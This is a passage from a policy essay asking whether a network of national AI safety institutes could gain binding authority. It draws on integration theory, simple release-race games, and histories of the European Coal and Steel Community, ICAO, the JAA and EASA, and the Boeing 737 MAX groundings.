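In a spill-around, governments cooperate on more tasks through separate specialised organisations but keep the decisions for themselves. For instance, the AI network's members might set up additional groups on biological risks and AI agents, none of which could bind anyone. In what Schmitter calls a build-up, the common body gains authority without taking on new subjects, as it would if members let the network decide which tests count. Governments "muddle about" when they try to keep troubled cooperation going without changing its institutions. In a spillback, they withdraw from earlier commitments.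 In encapsulation, cooperation settles into a stable routine within its original limits.

Schmitter expects the most common outcome to be encapsulation, in which governments look for an arrangement that meets their minimum common objectives and then try to shield it from outside disturbance. He notes that hundreds, perhaps thousands, of such international arrangements provide a service without affecting their members' sovereignty.

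Schmitter's reasoning implies that good work by the institutes may not lead to stronger powers, because governments that are satisfied with what they get from cooperation have no reason to change it. Moderate dissatisfaction, especially over whether the benefits are fairly shared, may persuade them to give the common body more authority or resources, but severe dissatisfaction is more likely to make them leave. Members would therefore have to be dissatisfied enough to want a stronger network but not enough to abandon it. The network is also new. Schmitter thinks governments lose least by withdrawing in the early years, when they have committed little, and that they hesitate to give more authority to an organisation that has not yet proved itself.

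Moravcsik regards this vocabulary as a sign of weakness because neofunctionalists introduced terms for stagnation and retreat after their original prediction had failed. A theory with a term for every outcome is hard to refute. Schmitter, however, says it would count against his version if a common body gained authority without any earlier tension or disappointment, or if such problems arose and governments neither compensated for them nor looked for alternatives.

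### Two games with different solutions

Moravcsik says that governments create common institutions either to coordinate with one another or to make their promises credible. Two simple games show why these are different problems. In each cell, State A's payoff comes first and State B's second. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

In the first game, the states choose between two test protocols, X and Y. State A's laboratory designed X and State B's designed Y, so each state prefers its own, but the results are useful only if both use the same protocol.

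| | State B uses X | State B uses Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| **State A uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **State A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The states may argue for some time about which protocol to adopt, as governments did over the telecommunications arrangements that the political scientist Stephen Krasner studied. But once both use protocol X, neither gains by switching alone. If either did, State A's benefit would fall from 3 to 0 and State B's from 2 to 0, so the agreement needs no inspectors or penalties.

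In the second game, each state decides whether its leading developer must wait for tests or may release a new model immediately. A state whose developer releases first gains customers and perhaps a military advantage. If both states allow immediate release, neither gets ahead and both face the risks of untested models.

| | State B waits | State B releases |
|---|---:|---:|
| **State A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
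| **State A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State B waits, State A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If State B releases, State A gets 1 by releasing and nothing by waiting. Releasing is therefore better for State A whatever State B does, and the same holds for State B. Both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

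Now suppose the states have already solved the first game and share a protocol. This makes tests cheaper and more informative, so waiting becomes more attractive. If the protocol adds half a point for any state that waits, each state gets 3.5 points when both wait, and a state that waits alone gets 0.5. A state still does better by releasing, since it gets 4 points if the other waits and 1 if the other releases, so the shared protocol improves the tests without changing what either state does.

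It would change their behaviour if it added more than one point, perhaps by cutting a test from months to days. A government could also change its behaviour if it concluded from the results that releasing an untested model would do more than one point of harm at home. This is the best argument for expecting technical work to influence the second game, and it resembles Peter Haas's account of how experts change what governments want. But a government could learn about that harm from its own institute, without a common protocol.

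Inspection works by making release less attractive. Suppose a state gains one point by breaking its promise to wait, but loses 3 points if inspectors catch it. If they catch half of all breaches, the average loss is 1.5 points, which is more than the gain. Catching just over a third would be enough. A common protocol would help inspectors decide whether a developer had completed the required tests. But somebody must also have the right to examine the developer's records and impose the penalty, which wasn't necessary in the first game.

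States that expect to meet again may not need a penalty to keep cooperating. Suppose each waits as long as the other does, and never waits again after a breach. If every round has a 50% chance of leading to another, they can expect two rounds on average. Waiting throughout is then worth 6, while releasing at once is worth 5, with 4 from the first round and an average of 1 from later rounds. Waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above one in three.

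This result is fragile. If a state can hide a breach for one extra round, cooperation can last only if the chance of another round is above about 58%. If releasing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, because the leader gains a lasting advantage, that chance has to be above 78% even when the other state notices a breach at once. Repeated play also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since a state that expects its rival to release every time does best to release too. A third state outside the agreement could also undermine it, and China does not belong to the network.

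### Rival expectations for the institutes

Some developments would fit either side's theory. Regular meetings are compatible with both encapsulation and slow progress towards common authority, and a larger secretariat might only organise more meetings. Better evidence comes from cases where cooperation disadvantages a government in some way and the government accepts it anyway.

| What to observe | What neofunctionalists expect | What critics expect |
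|---|---|---|
| Participation under political strain | Institutes keep working together during disputes because officials and companies press governments not to interrupt them | Governments suspend or narrow the work when it touches security, and resume it on their own terms |
| Use of each other's results | Institutes skip tests that a partner has already run, and governments base decisions on the partner's results | Institutes compare results but repeat any test on which an important national decision depends |
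| Written rights of access | Governments replace voluntary access with legal rights, and eventually extend some of them to foreign institutes | Access depends on company consent or separate deals, and the developer's home government can interrupt it |
| Growth of a secretariat | Members create a permanent staff with its own budget and the right to propose new commitments | One member coordinates the work, or a small staff arranges meetings and edits documents |
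| Entry into law | Several legislatures require the common tests, and disputes over results then create demand for a shared way to settle them | Legislatures write their own tests, or borrow the common ones and keep control of the pass mark and the final decision |

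## The record in European coal and steel

Haas drew neofunctionalism from the European Coal and Steel Community, so the theory should fit that case well. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded the Community in 1951, and six years later they agreed to create a common market for nearly everything they produced. Niemann and Schmitter write that events seemed to vindicate the theory until the mid-1960s. But the Community was never purely technical, because its executive could give orders to companies and governments from the start. The network of AI safety institutes has no such power.

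### Binding powers from the start

On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority whose decisions would bind both countries and any others that joined. In the *Schuman Declaration* he called this "a first step in the federation of Europe" and said it would make war between France and Germany "materially impossible".

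France also had a more immediate reason. After the war the Allies controlled German heavy industry through the International Ruhr Authority, but by 1949 the United States planned to restore a largely sovereign Germany. According to *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007), Schuman wanted to prevent Germany from regaining sole control of its coal and steel. French steelmakers also wanted reliable access to German coal. Germany could replace the victors' controls with rules that applied equally to everyone. Both governments preferred a common authority to what they expected without one, and they agreed to it without years of joint technical work beforehand.

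Jean Monnet, the French planning official who drafted the proposal, wanted the High Authority to be highly independent. Dutch negotiators insisted on a council of ministers to control it. The outcome was the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), usually called the Treaty of Paris. The High Authority had nine members, who served six-year terms, decided by majority and could not take instructions from any government. Their main powers were these:

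| Subject | What the High Authority could do | Limits and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Levy a charge on coal and steel production | Up to 1% of average value, or more if two-thirds of the council agreed |
| Information | Demand data from companies and check it | Fines of up to 1% of annual turnover for evasion or false information |
| Prices | Make companies publish prices, ban discrimination between buyers and set maximum prices | Fines of up to twice the value of the improper sales, and double that for a second offence |
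| Cartels | Rule on whether agreements between companies were lawful | Fines of up to twice the turnover in the products concerned, or in some cases 10% of annual turnover |
| Falling demand | Declare a "manifest crisis" and set production quotas | Only with the council's consent; fines of up to the value of the excess production |
| Governments in breach | Withhold payments, or let other members take countermeasures | Only with two-thirds of the council; the government could appeal to the court |

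National authorities had to enforce the High Authority's fines without reopening the case. Its inspectors had the same powers as the tax officials of the country they were visiting. AI institutes, by contrast, usually depend on the developer's consent.

Companies and governments could challenge the High Authority before a court of seven judges. The judges could annul a decision that exceeded the Authority's powers or broke the treaty, though they generally could not review its economic judgement. An assembly of national parliamentarians could force all nine members of the Authority to resign by a two-thirds vote.

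The council could outvote a government. When the treaty required the council's consent, a majority of the six ministers was enough, provided that it included a country producing at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. France or Germany could therefore lose a vote, although the smaller members could not overrule both of them together. The Community began at the last of the six steps on the scale, with governments pooling authority in the council and delegating authority to the High Authority.

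### What Haas observed

Haas wanted to know how organised groups would respond to such a body. He compared the positions of political parties, trade associations and trade unions in 1952, when the High Authority began work, with their positions in 1957. He also looked at how the six governments had behaved and at the associations that producers, unions and parties had formed across borders.

Haas found that steel trade between the members had grown, that the High Authority had some influence and that groups were organising to pursue common goals. In one of the clearest examples of change, the German Social Democrats voted against the Treaty of Paris and five years later voted for the treaties that created the wider common market. Haas concluded that the Community had the "power to redirect the loyalties and expectations of political actors".

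Comparing the Social Democrats' position at two dates cannot separate the Community's influence from everything else that changed in between. Western Europe's economies grew quickly in those years, and West Germany regained its sovereignty in 1955. The party might have softened its position even without the Community.

Some evidence also suggests that loyalties had moved less than Haas thought. *German Businessmen and Union Leaders and the Schuman Plan* (1960) reports that when German leaders were asked to choose between reunifying their country and uniting Western Europe, union leaders usually chose reunification, while business leaders tended to choose Western Europe, "sometimes shamefacedly". The union leaders doubted that a united Europe would adopt socialist policies, because Catholics and Christian Democrats were strong in the six countries and communists outnumbered socialists on the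 French and Italian left. They judged the new centre by its likely policies, as Haas would have expected, but on that basis they preferred the nation.

Haas paid most attention to what groups said and how they organised. Alter and Steinberg looked at compliance and found that companies and governments often broke the rules. The French government kept controlling domestic steel prices in violation of the treaty. Germany delayed breaking up its concentrated steel industry, and the effort had ended by 1958. Even the opening of the common market in February 1953 was mostly symbolic, because no tariffs or quotas were protecting coal and iron ore at the time.

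The High Authority failed most openly at enforcing its price rules. Companies had to publish their prices and keep to them, but in 1954 the High Authority admitted that most were not doing so. It responded by letting them deviate from the published price by up to 2.5%. Haas took this as a sign of flexibility. The economist William Diebold thought it showed that the High Authority could not enforce its own rules. Challengers from France and Italy then contested the concession in court and won. The ruling held the High Authority to a treaty that many of the companies it supervised were breaking.

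Alter and Steinberg's explanation is that the problem the Community was meant to solve had largely gone away. France had feared a shortage of German coal, but transport became cheaper and American coal plentiful. Governments then found they preferred protected national industries to competition. This counts against a theory that relies on governments continuing to pursue their original goal. It also suggests that formal powers are weaker than they look when few of the people subject to them want them used.

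### From the failed army to the common market

The six governments had meanwhile tried to extend the model to defence. After the Korean War began in 1950, the United States wanted West Germany to rearm, and France proposed a European army that would include German soldiers without restoring a separate German general staff. The six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in 1952. The French National Assembly refused to ratify it in August 1954, and plans for a European Political Community collapsed as well. West Germany joined NATO the following year.

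Hoffmann's argument about vital interests fits this outcome well. France accepted common control of coal and steel but would not place its army under similar control. A neofunctionalist can fairly object that nothing about selling coal required a common army. The plan came from a military emergency and skipped the small steps by which spillover is supposed to work, so its defeat does not refute the theory. Still, after two years of experience with the High Authority, too few French deputies were willing to accept another supranational body in a more sensitive field.

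Monnet decided to leave the High Authority after the defeat. In *Interview de Jean Monnet*, held by the Fondation Jean Monnet pour l'Europe, he explained that coal and steel were under way but only a beginning, and that he could do more for European unity elsewhere. He took his ideas to Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, who wrote to other governments in April 1955. Foreign ministers met at Messina that June and set up a committee under Spaak. Its work led to the two Treaties of Rome of March 1957, which created the European Economic Community (EEC) and Euratom, a separate community for atomic energy.

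The coal and steel community helped bring this about. Pierre Uri, a High Authority official, drafted much of the Spaak committee's report, and the negotiators used the Treaty of Paris as a template. The governments had also worked together through common institutions for several years. Without the community, an agreement on so large a market might have taken longer or included different countries.

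The governments did not extend the High Authority's powers to the rest of the economy. Under the Treaty of Paris, the High Authority could withhold money from a government that broke the rules. Under the Rome treaty, the new Commission could only take the government to court, which could declare that it had failed in its obligations. Alter and Steinberg conclude that the governments wanted less supranational authority than they had tried before. Cooperation covered far more of the economy while enforcement against governments became weaker, which is closer to Schmitter's spill-around than to the path Haas predicted.

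Moravcsik attributes both the Rome treaties and the farm policy that followed to commercial interests. If he is right, the six countries could have wanted a common market even without pooling coal and steel. Uri's role is hard to dismiss entirely, but it helps explain how the negotiators wrote the agreement more than why their governments wanted one.

The British economic historian Alan Milward went further and argued that integration strengthened national governments. After the depression and the war, these governments had promised their citizens jobs, welfare and protection for farmers, and they needed secure foreign markets to help pay for these promises. *A Theoretical Vacuum* quotes his claim that integration was "deliberately conceived and developed to preserve the nation-state". Haas expected loyalty to move away from national governments, whereas Milward thought these governments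 gave up some powers to keep their citizens' loyalty.

*A Theoretical Vacuum* calls Milward's thesis "fanciful" and objects that little evidence of such a grand design has turned up. The objection is strongest against the word "deliberately". Even without a grand design, governments could have used common institutions to support national policies one problem at a time. Their response to the coal crisis of 1959 looks much like this.

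### The coal crisis of 1959

By the end of the 1950s, Europe had too much coal. In 1959 TIME's *Western Europe* reported more than 14 million surplus tons in the Ruhr, where 20,000 miners had lost their jobs, and another 7 million tons in Belgium. European mines had lost customers to cheap American coal and oil. In theory the conditions for spillover were good. The six member states shared a problem that national measures were not solving, and a common body had a plan and the treaty power to carry it out.

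The High Authority asked the council to declare a manifest crisis so that the Authority could impose quotas on production and imports. Ludwig Erhard, the German economics minister, opposed production quotas and preferred national tariffs on imported coal and higher taxes on competing fuels. Italy and Luxembourg wanted to keep buying cheap American coal. French officials complained that cutting French output to help Belgium would mean "exporting unemployment into France".

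The ministers voted on 14 May 1959. France, Germany and Italy voted against the High Authority's plan, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for it, according to Laybourn's report for Le Monde, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan* (1959). *The ECSC in difficulties*, a later history by the Luxembourg research centre CVCE, describes all six as opposing direct intervention, but Laybourn's report, written the day after the vote, is the better guide to how ministers voted. The plan would have passed if either France or Germany had changed sides, but not if only Italy had, because the majority had to include a large producer.

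The French minister in the chair, Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, denied that the council was taking away the High Authority's crisis power. He said ministers had only refused permission to use it for a plan they considered too interventionist. The treaty also made it easier for the High Authority to act in a shortage than in a glut. In a severe shortage, it could divide coal and steel among the members itself if the ministers failed to agree unanimously on how to do so, but in a glut it needed the approval of a majority of ministers before it could act at all.

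Belgium had threatened to separate its coal market from the rest of the Community if the meeting produced no solution. The ministers agreed that evening to raise the fund for Belgium's partly unemployed miners from $2 million to $5 million, and the Belgian government received permission to subsidise its mines under the High Authority's supervision. The outcome supports the modest version of Milward's argument, because a common institution helped a national government look after its own workers while the larger members kept control of their coal.

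The High Authority then attempted almost a textbook case of functional spillover. Oil was undermining the coal market but lay outside the Authority's powers, so from 1960 the Authority called for a common energy market. According to CVCE, it did not have the means to put this into effect. The technical link between the two sectors had become obvious, but the governments preferred to deal with oil's effects on coal at home.

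The governments agreed to use the crisis power only after another slump. In the first year of the steel crisis that began in 1974, prices inside the Community fell by 40%. Voluntary measures and national rescues followed, but they cost a great deal and achieved little. In 1981 the council declared a manifest crisis, and the Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's functions, imposed quotas covering about 80% of steel products. Germany dropped its opposition in return for a plan to phase out subsidies.

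The neofunctionalist argument fits this case better. Governments had tried to solve the problem separately, failed, and turned to a common authority. Alter and Steinberg add that American trade pressure encouraged a joint response and that politicians were glad to let Community officials take the blame for plant closures. They also point out that the Treaty of Paris would expire after fifty years, so governments could allow the Commission extraordinary powers over steel without fearing that it would keep them indefinitely.

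The change did not last. Governments kept rescuing their own steel companies during the crisis, and when firms in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany asked for similar intervention in the early 1990s, the governments refused. The treaty expired on 23 July 2002. Alter and Steinberg find that no constituency ever existed for integration as such, only groups that supported or opposed particular policies. This finding is a serious problem for Haas's claim about loyalties, but less of one for the revised versions of his theory.

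### The empty chair

The EEC had a more dramatic confrontation in 1965, when Walter Hallstein, the Commission's president, proposed a package that linked the financing of the common farm policy to two other changes. The Community would receive its own income from tariffs and farm levies, and the European Parliament would gain more say over the budget. France badly wanted the farm money, and Hallstein hoped the French would accept the other two changes to get it, much as Haas's theory of mediated bargains would suggest.

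De Gaulle refused, and in the summer of 1965 French ministers stopped attending the council. He also objected to the treaty's timetable, under which the council would soon decide more subjects by majority vote. The boycott ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg compromise. France insisted that when a country's very important interests were at stake, ministers had to keep negotiating until everyone agreed. The other five member states did not accept this as a legal rule, but in practice governments treated it as a veto.

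In the Fondation Jean Monnet pour l'Europe's *Interview de Monsieur Norbert Kohlhase* (2010), Kohlhase, who appeared on France's list of complaints about the Community, noted that some countries that had opposed the veto later used it. The deal therefore suited more governments than France's, even if only de Gaulle had been willing to boycott the Community to get it.

Still, de Gaulle did come back. French farmers pressed him to save the common farm policy, and their main organisation turned against him in the presidential election of December 1965, when he failed to win outright in the first round. This resembles the domestic pressure Haas described. It was strong enough to protect an existing benefit, but it did not make France accept majority voting. Moravcsik reads the episode as an effort to secure the farm policy and prevent a later majority from undoing it. Haas acknowledged that de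 Gaulle had proved the neofunctionalists wrong.

### The court's unexpected influence

The best evidence for spillover comes from the court. The Treaty of Paris allowed companies as well as governments to bring cases, and by the end of 1963 the judges had heard 226 on coal and steel. Their rulings did not always achieve much. In 1956 Dutch coal producers challenged a German bonus for miners that gave German mines a cost advantage. The court ruled against the bonus in 1961, and Germany took another three years to repeal it. After 1963 coal and steel cases fell to about five or six a year, perhaps because the High Authority was making few decisions worth contesting.

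One procedure lasted much longer. If a party to a national lawsuit disputed the validity of a High Authority decision, the national judge had to refer the question to the Community's court. The Rome treaty kept this procedure and widened it, so that national judges could also ask what the treaty itself meant.

In 1963 the European Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a Dutch transport company, Van Gend en Loos, contested a higher import duty on a chemical from Germany. The court held that the Treaty of Rome gave private parties rights that national judges had to protect. A year later, in a dispute over an Italian's small electricity bill, it held that Community law took precedence over conflicting national law. Governments had not written either principle into the treaty. Companies and individuals could now enforce Community rules in national courts, which their governments were used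 to obeying, and each case gave the European Court another chance to develop the law.

This is much closer to what Haas had in mind, although he had expected more from interest groups and officials than from judges. A procedure designed for coal and steel passed into a wider treaty and gradually gave the common institutions authority that few governments had foreseen. Moravcsik can reply that governments created the court and kept accepting its rulings because they valued a reliable common market. That may explain why they tolerated the court, but not why the law developed so far beyond what they had written. But the court had binding jurisdiction from the beginning, so its example shows how legal authority can grow and offers little evidence of how a body without any could acquire it.

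### Implications for bodies without powers

European judges expanded the rules by applying them to disputes, but the network of AI institutes has no binding rules for judges to apply. This route to greater authority, the most successful in the European case, would therefore open for AI only after governments had created legal duties and given a court or tribunal the power to interpret them.

The bargain of 1950 is also hard to reproduce. Germany accepted a joint authority over coal and steel partly because it was already under foreign control and could gain equal status. No foreign body supervises American AI developers, so the United States would not free itself from outside control by submitting to a joint authority.

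An institution's weakness might make governments more willing to cooperate through it. Alter and Steinberg suggest that the High Authority's readiness to step back reassured governments that they could control such bodies, which may have made the wider common market easier to accept. Governments may likewise let the AI institutes work together because the network cannot overrule them. The network could then attract more members and tasks. But the EEC's founders widened cooperation while weakening enforcement, and governments could do the same with AI.

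Governments gave the High Authority its powers before the shared technical work began, so the coal and steel case cannot show whether years of technical cooperation lead governments to grant such powers later. Civil aviation is a closer test because European regulators developed common safety standards for decades before the EU created an aviation safety agency.

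## The record in civil aviation

Delegates from more than fifty countries met in Chicago in November 1944 to plan civil aviation after the war. They agreed on how to set safety standards, but not on which airlines could fly where. The treaty they concluded on 7 December, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (usually called the Chicago Convention), still governs international flying.

Article 1 of the Chicago Convention recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 6, a scheduled airline needs a state's permission to fly into or over that territory. Governments limited the convention to civil aircraft, excluding military, customs and police aircraft, and so avoided the subject where Hoffmann would have expected them to resist most.

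### Common standards with a way out

The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. ICAO adopts standards for airworthiness, pilots' licences, air traffic control and other technical matters. A commission of aviation experts sends recommended changes to ICAO's Council, which now has 36 elected member states. The Council needs a two-thirds vote, or 24 states, to adopt a change. The change takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council allows, unless a majority of all ICAO members, at least 97 states, register their disapproval.

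A government that loses the vote on a standard can still decline to follow it. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or prefers a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference, within 60 days if the standard has been amended. ICAO then informs the other members. According to the European Commission (2025), a filed difference may mean that the national rule is stricter than the standard, works by other means, or offers less protection. The only exception is over the high seas, where no state is sovereign and states cannot opt out of ICAO's rules of the air.

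Lawyers have never fully agreed on what to call such standards. ICAO told its members in a letter about its *Adoption of Amendment 41 to Annex 6 Part II* (2024) that the standards have "conditional binding force". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls them "presumptively binding". Panama's delegation recorded in 1944 that it understood them to be recommendations.

Under Article 33, members must accept an airworthiness certificate or crew licence from the state that registered the aircraft, provided that state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. A government can still apply lower standards at home, but other members then no longer have to accept its certificates and licences. If an aircraft fell short of a standard when the state certified it, the certificate must list every shortfall, and the aircraft needs permission from each country it enters.

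AI institutes could borrow this arrangement. Their governments could agree on minimum settings and a pass mark for a test of hacking ability. No government would have to obey a majority, because any member could openly depart from these standards, but the others could then insist on testing that member's models themselves.

The arrangement depends on honest notification, and states' record of notifying ICAO is mediocre. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO of them. That is up from under 30% in an older ICAO finding, reproduced by the standards seller GlobalSpec. In 2018 ICAO reported fewer than 50 replies to its letters about amendments to the standards on border formalities, and it did not know whether many countries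 applied most of those standards.

### Governments kept control of routes

At the 1944 Chicago conference, the United States, which had a large fleet of long-range aircraft, wanted airlines to compete with few restrictions. Britain wanted an international authority to share out routes and flights. Australia and New Zealand proposed international ownership of the airlines on the main routes. No plan won enough support, so Article 6 of the resulting convention left each government free to grant or withhold access.

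The Americans and the British settled their own dispute in Bermuda in February 1946. Their agreement listed the routes that each side's airlines could fly and gave both governments a say over fares. Airlines could decide how often to fly, subject to later review. For decades, governments used the agreement as a model for other bilateral agreements. In 1976, Britain gave notice that it would end the agreement because it thought American airlines had too much of the traffic. The two countries signed a more restrictive agreement the following year.

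Civil aviation is an awkward case for neofunctionalists, who expect technical cooperation to spill over into related areas. Common standards made international flights easier to run, which made access to routes more valuable, and airlines had good reason to complain about separate deals with each country. ICAO had a permanent staff and an elected council that could have taken on the work, yet after eighty years it still does not allocate routes. Mitrany thought aviation needed one organisation for the whole world. Governments created one for technical matters such as runway markings and pilots' licences, but kept control of who could earn money from flying.

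### Audits and the threat of losing a market

For its first fifty years ICAO largely relied on governments to report whether they applied its standards. Its present audit programme began in 1999, after accidents rose in the late 1980s and the 1990s. The auditors check whether a country has the laws, staff and procedures to inspect its own airlines, airports and air traffic controllers, but do not inspect airlines themselves. From 2022 to 2024 they worked from a list of 790 questions. A country's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily, so a country with 420 satisfactory answers to 600 applicable questions scores 70%.

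ICAO reported in July 2026 that the worldwide average score had reached 69% in 2025. Among the 159 states with results under the current method, the average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Individual countries can improve much faster. Nigeria's score rose from 70% in 2023 to 91% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). When ICAO compared successive audits of the same states, it found that scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.

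Countries are better at passing laws than at acting on them. The average in 2024 was 78% for basic aviation law but 57% for resolving safety problems. In western and central Africa, the figures were 83% and 36%. About 45% of states do not ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified staff, partly because airlines pay better. AI safety institutes face the same competition for staff from AI developers.

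The audits are also slow. ICAO carried out 20 audit activities in 2025, and another seven were postponed, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). Auditors recorded 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. The official in charge of the programme wants to explore a time limit on old results. Flying is nevertheless very safe, with four fatal accidents in 38 million scheduled commercial flights in 2025. ICAO credits the audits with part of the long improvement in safety, along with better technology and other measures, but their effects are hard to separate.

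ICAO cannot fine a country that does badly in a safety audit. In serious cases it declares a "significant safety concern" and, as ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains, informs all members so that they can act. Governments that control large markets impose the real penalty.

The American programme is older than ICAO's. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the FAA began to assess whether foreign regulators, rather than individual airlines, met ICAO's standards. Airlines from a Category 1 country can open routes to the United States and sell seats jointly with American airlines. Bahrain's airlines gained these rights in November 2024. Airlines from a Category 2 country can continue their existing services but cannot add new ones. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the FAA put Costa Rica in Category 2 in 2019. Broderick counted 78 countries in Category 1 and five in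 Category 2 in 2024 (*FAA Eyes Changes To Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program*).

The European Union can ban airlines. In January 2004 an Egyptian charter aircraft crashed into the Red Sea and killed all 148 people on board, most of them French. The public then learned that Switzerland had already banned the airline. EU governments agreed to replace their separate bans with a common list, which the Commission first published in March 2006. The Commission can ban one airline or every airline under a regulator it does not trust, and all member states must enforce the decision.

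These sanctions have mattered far more than the convention's own dispute procedure. The Council can rule on a dispute between states, and members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final decision. But the Council first decided a case on its merits in May 2025, when it found Russia in breach of the convention over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014.

This pattern fits Moravcsik's work, since countries with large markets can penalise those with small markets, which cannot respond in kind. Costa Rica needs flights to Miami more than the United States needs flights to San José. Still, the FAA judges foreign regulators against ICAO's standards, which makes its ratings easier to defend than ratings based on purely American rules. The technical work gave powerful governments a common standard, but those governments imposed the penalties themselves.

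### Europe's club of regulators

Unlike ICAO, the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) began without a treaty, which makes them the closest parallel to the network of AI institutes. In 1970 a group of western European regulators started to write common airworthiness codes, at first for large aircraft and engines. Manufacturers had begun to build aircraft such as the Airbus across several countries and wanted to avoid meeting different rules in each. The JAA later wrote codes for maintenance, airline operations and pilots' licences.

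Ratajczyk (2014) explains in *Regional aviation safety organisations* that the JAA could recommend these codes but could not enact them or issue certificates on its members' behalf. Governments sometimes changed the codes when they turned them into national law. AIN's *European regulatory agency moves closer*, a trade report from shortly before the JAA's replacement opened, described the resulting variations as "sometimes costly and contradictory". Even where the wording was the same, national authorities interpreted it differently. The neofunctionalist argument depends on technical cooperation leaving problems of this kind unsolved.

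Unlike most AI institutes, the JAA's members were regulators with legal powers at home, so each could apply the common code to the companies it supervised.

In December 1991, the European Community made some of the codes binding in every member state. Regulation 3922/91 listed them in an annex and required governments to recognise one another's certificates under them. Codes written by a body without powers had taken about twenty years to become Community law. But the regulation set only limited rules on airworthiness and maintenance, according to the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which later took over the JAA's work. The Community did not adopt the code for airline operations until 2006.

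Companies wanted more than the JAA provided. In December 1992 its board met European aviation associations, which saw an urgent need for a single airworthiness organisation. In 1998 Neil Kinnock, the European commissioner for transport, complained that the JAA had "not produced the single system sought by the industry". By then the Community had also opened air travel to competition. Rules on how long crews could work, or how airlines could lease aircraft, affected competition as well as safety, so the Commission could argue that a group of safety regulators should not settle such questions alone.

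Governments first tried and failed to create a stronger body by treaty, as a separate international organisation. By Ratajczyk's account, some governments argued that directly binding rules from a body outside the EU would require them to change their constitutions and perhaps hold referendums. Under European law, the EU could probably let an outside body decide individual cases but not make general rules, so the JAA's main weakness would have remained. Germany suggested using the EU's own institutions. Britain feared another transfer of power to Brussels and continued to favour a treaty.

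The Commission proposed an EU agency in 2000. The European Parliament and the Council of Ministers created EASA by an ordinary regulation in July 2002, and it opened in September 2003. The Flight Safety Foundation (2006) still thought much remained to be done before EASA could be a true pan-European regulator. The JAA closed on 30 June 2009.

Much the same countries, with the same regulators and the same industry complaints, failed to create binding authority by treaty and then created it through the EU. The EU already had a legislature whose regulations applied directly in every member state, a court to supervise the new agency, and a single market in which differences between national rules cost companies money. Governments did not have to design these institutions or get their parliaments to ratify them.

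The shift from the JAA to EASA is better evidence for spillover than anything in the coal and steel case except the growth of the court. Technical cooperation came first, its defects became costly, industry organised, and a central body pressed for a common solution. Moravcsik could reply that governments had already agreed to the single market for commercial reasons and that EASA only helped it work. That is a fair account of why the agency was possible, but it doesn't explain where the agency's rules came from or why so many people in the industry already considered the JAA inadequate.

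Governments also limited what they gave away. In 1958 the European court ruled for an Italian steel company against the High Authority, holding that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers but not broad discretion. Because of this ruling, EASA drafts legislation but cannot enact it. It can publish detailed technical specifications, which are formally non-binding until it applies them to a particular aircraft. It has considerable power in individual cases, since it certifies aircraft designs for all member states and can ground a type, as it did with the Dassault Falcon 7X in 2011. EU countries have also lost some of their freedom under Article 38, since the Council of the EU requires a common position before they notify ICAO of differences.

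EASA's authority spread only as far as the EU's single market. Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein are not EU members, but they take part in that market and accept its aviation safety law. Turkey belonged to the JAA but stayed outside EASA. Britain left EASA at the end of 2020, after Brexit, and its national regulator resumed certifying aircraft.

### When the lead regulator lost trust

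Article 33 deals with foreign aircraft on international flights. An airline that buys a foreign-built aircraft and registers it at home needs a certificate from its own authorities. Re-examining the whole design would take years, so these authorities usually rely heavily on the regulator in the manufacturer's country. The United States and the EU have had an agreement on this since 2011. The FAA is the lead regulator for Boeing aircraft.

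Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered automatic flight-control software, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017 and had let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's judgement.

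China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash. Dozens of other countries and EASA followed within two days, while the FAA maintained that it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019. Governments acted without a decision from ICAO, using the control over their airspace and their own airlines that the Chicago Convention had left them.

The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. EASA refused to rely on the FAA's approval of the design changes and finished its own review in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023. Regulators kept exchanging methods during the crisis, even when they would not rely on another country's results. Experts from nine foreign authorities, including China's and EASA, joined a review of how the FAA had certified the aircraft.

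If governments recognised one another's AI tests, CAISI would be in the FAA's position, since most leading developers are American. If it cleared a model that then did serious harm abroad, other governments would want their own tests, and any country that had let its testing capacity shrink would regret it. EASA could insist on a separate review because it had enough engineers and Boeing needed its approval to sell aircraft to European airlines. Britain's institute has capable staff but no such leverage over developers.

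### How far the model fits AI

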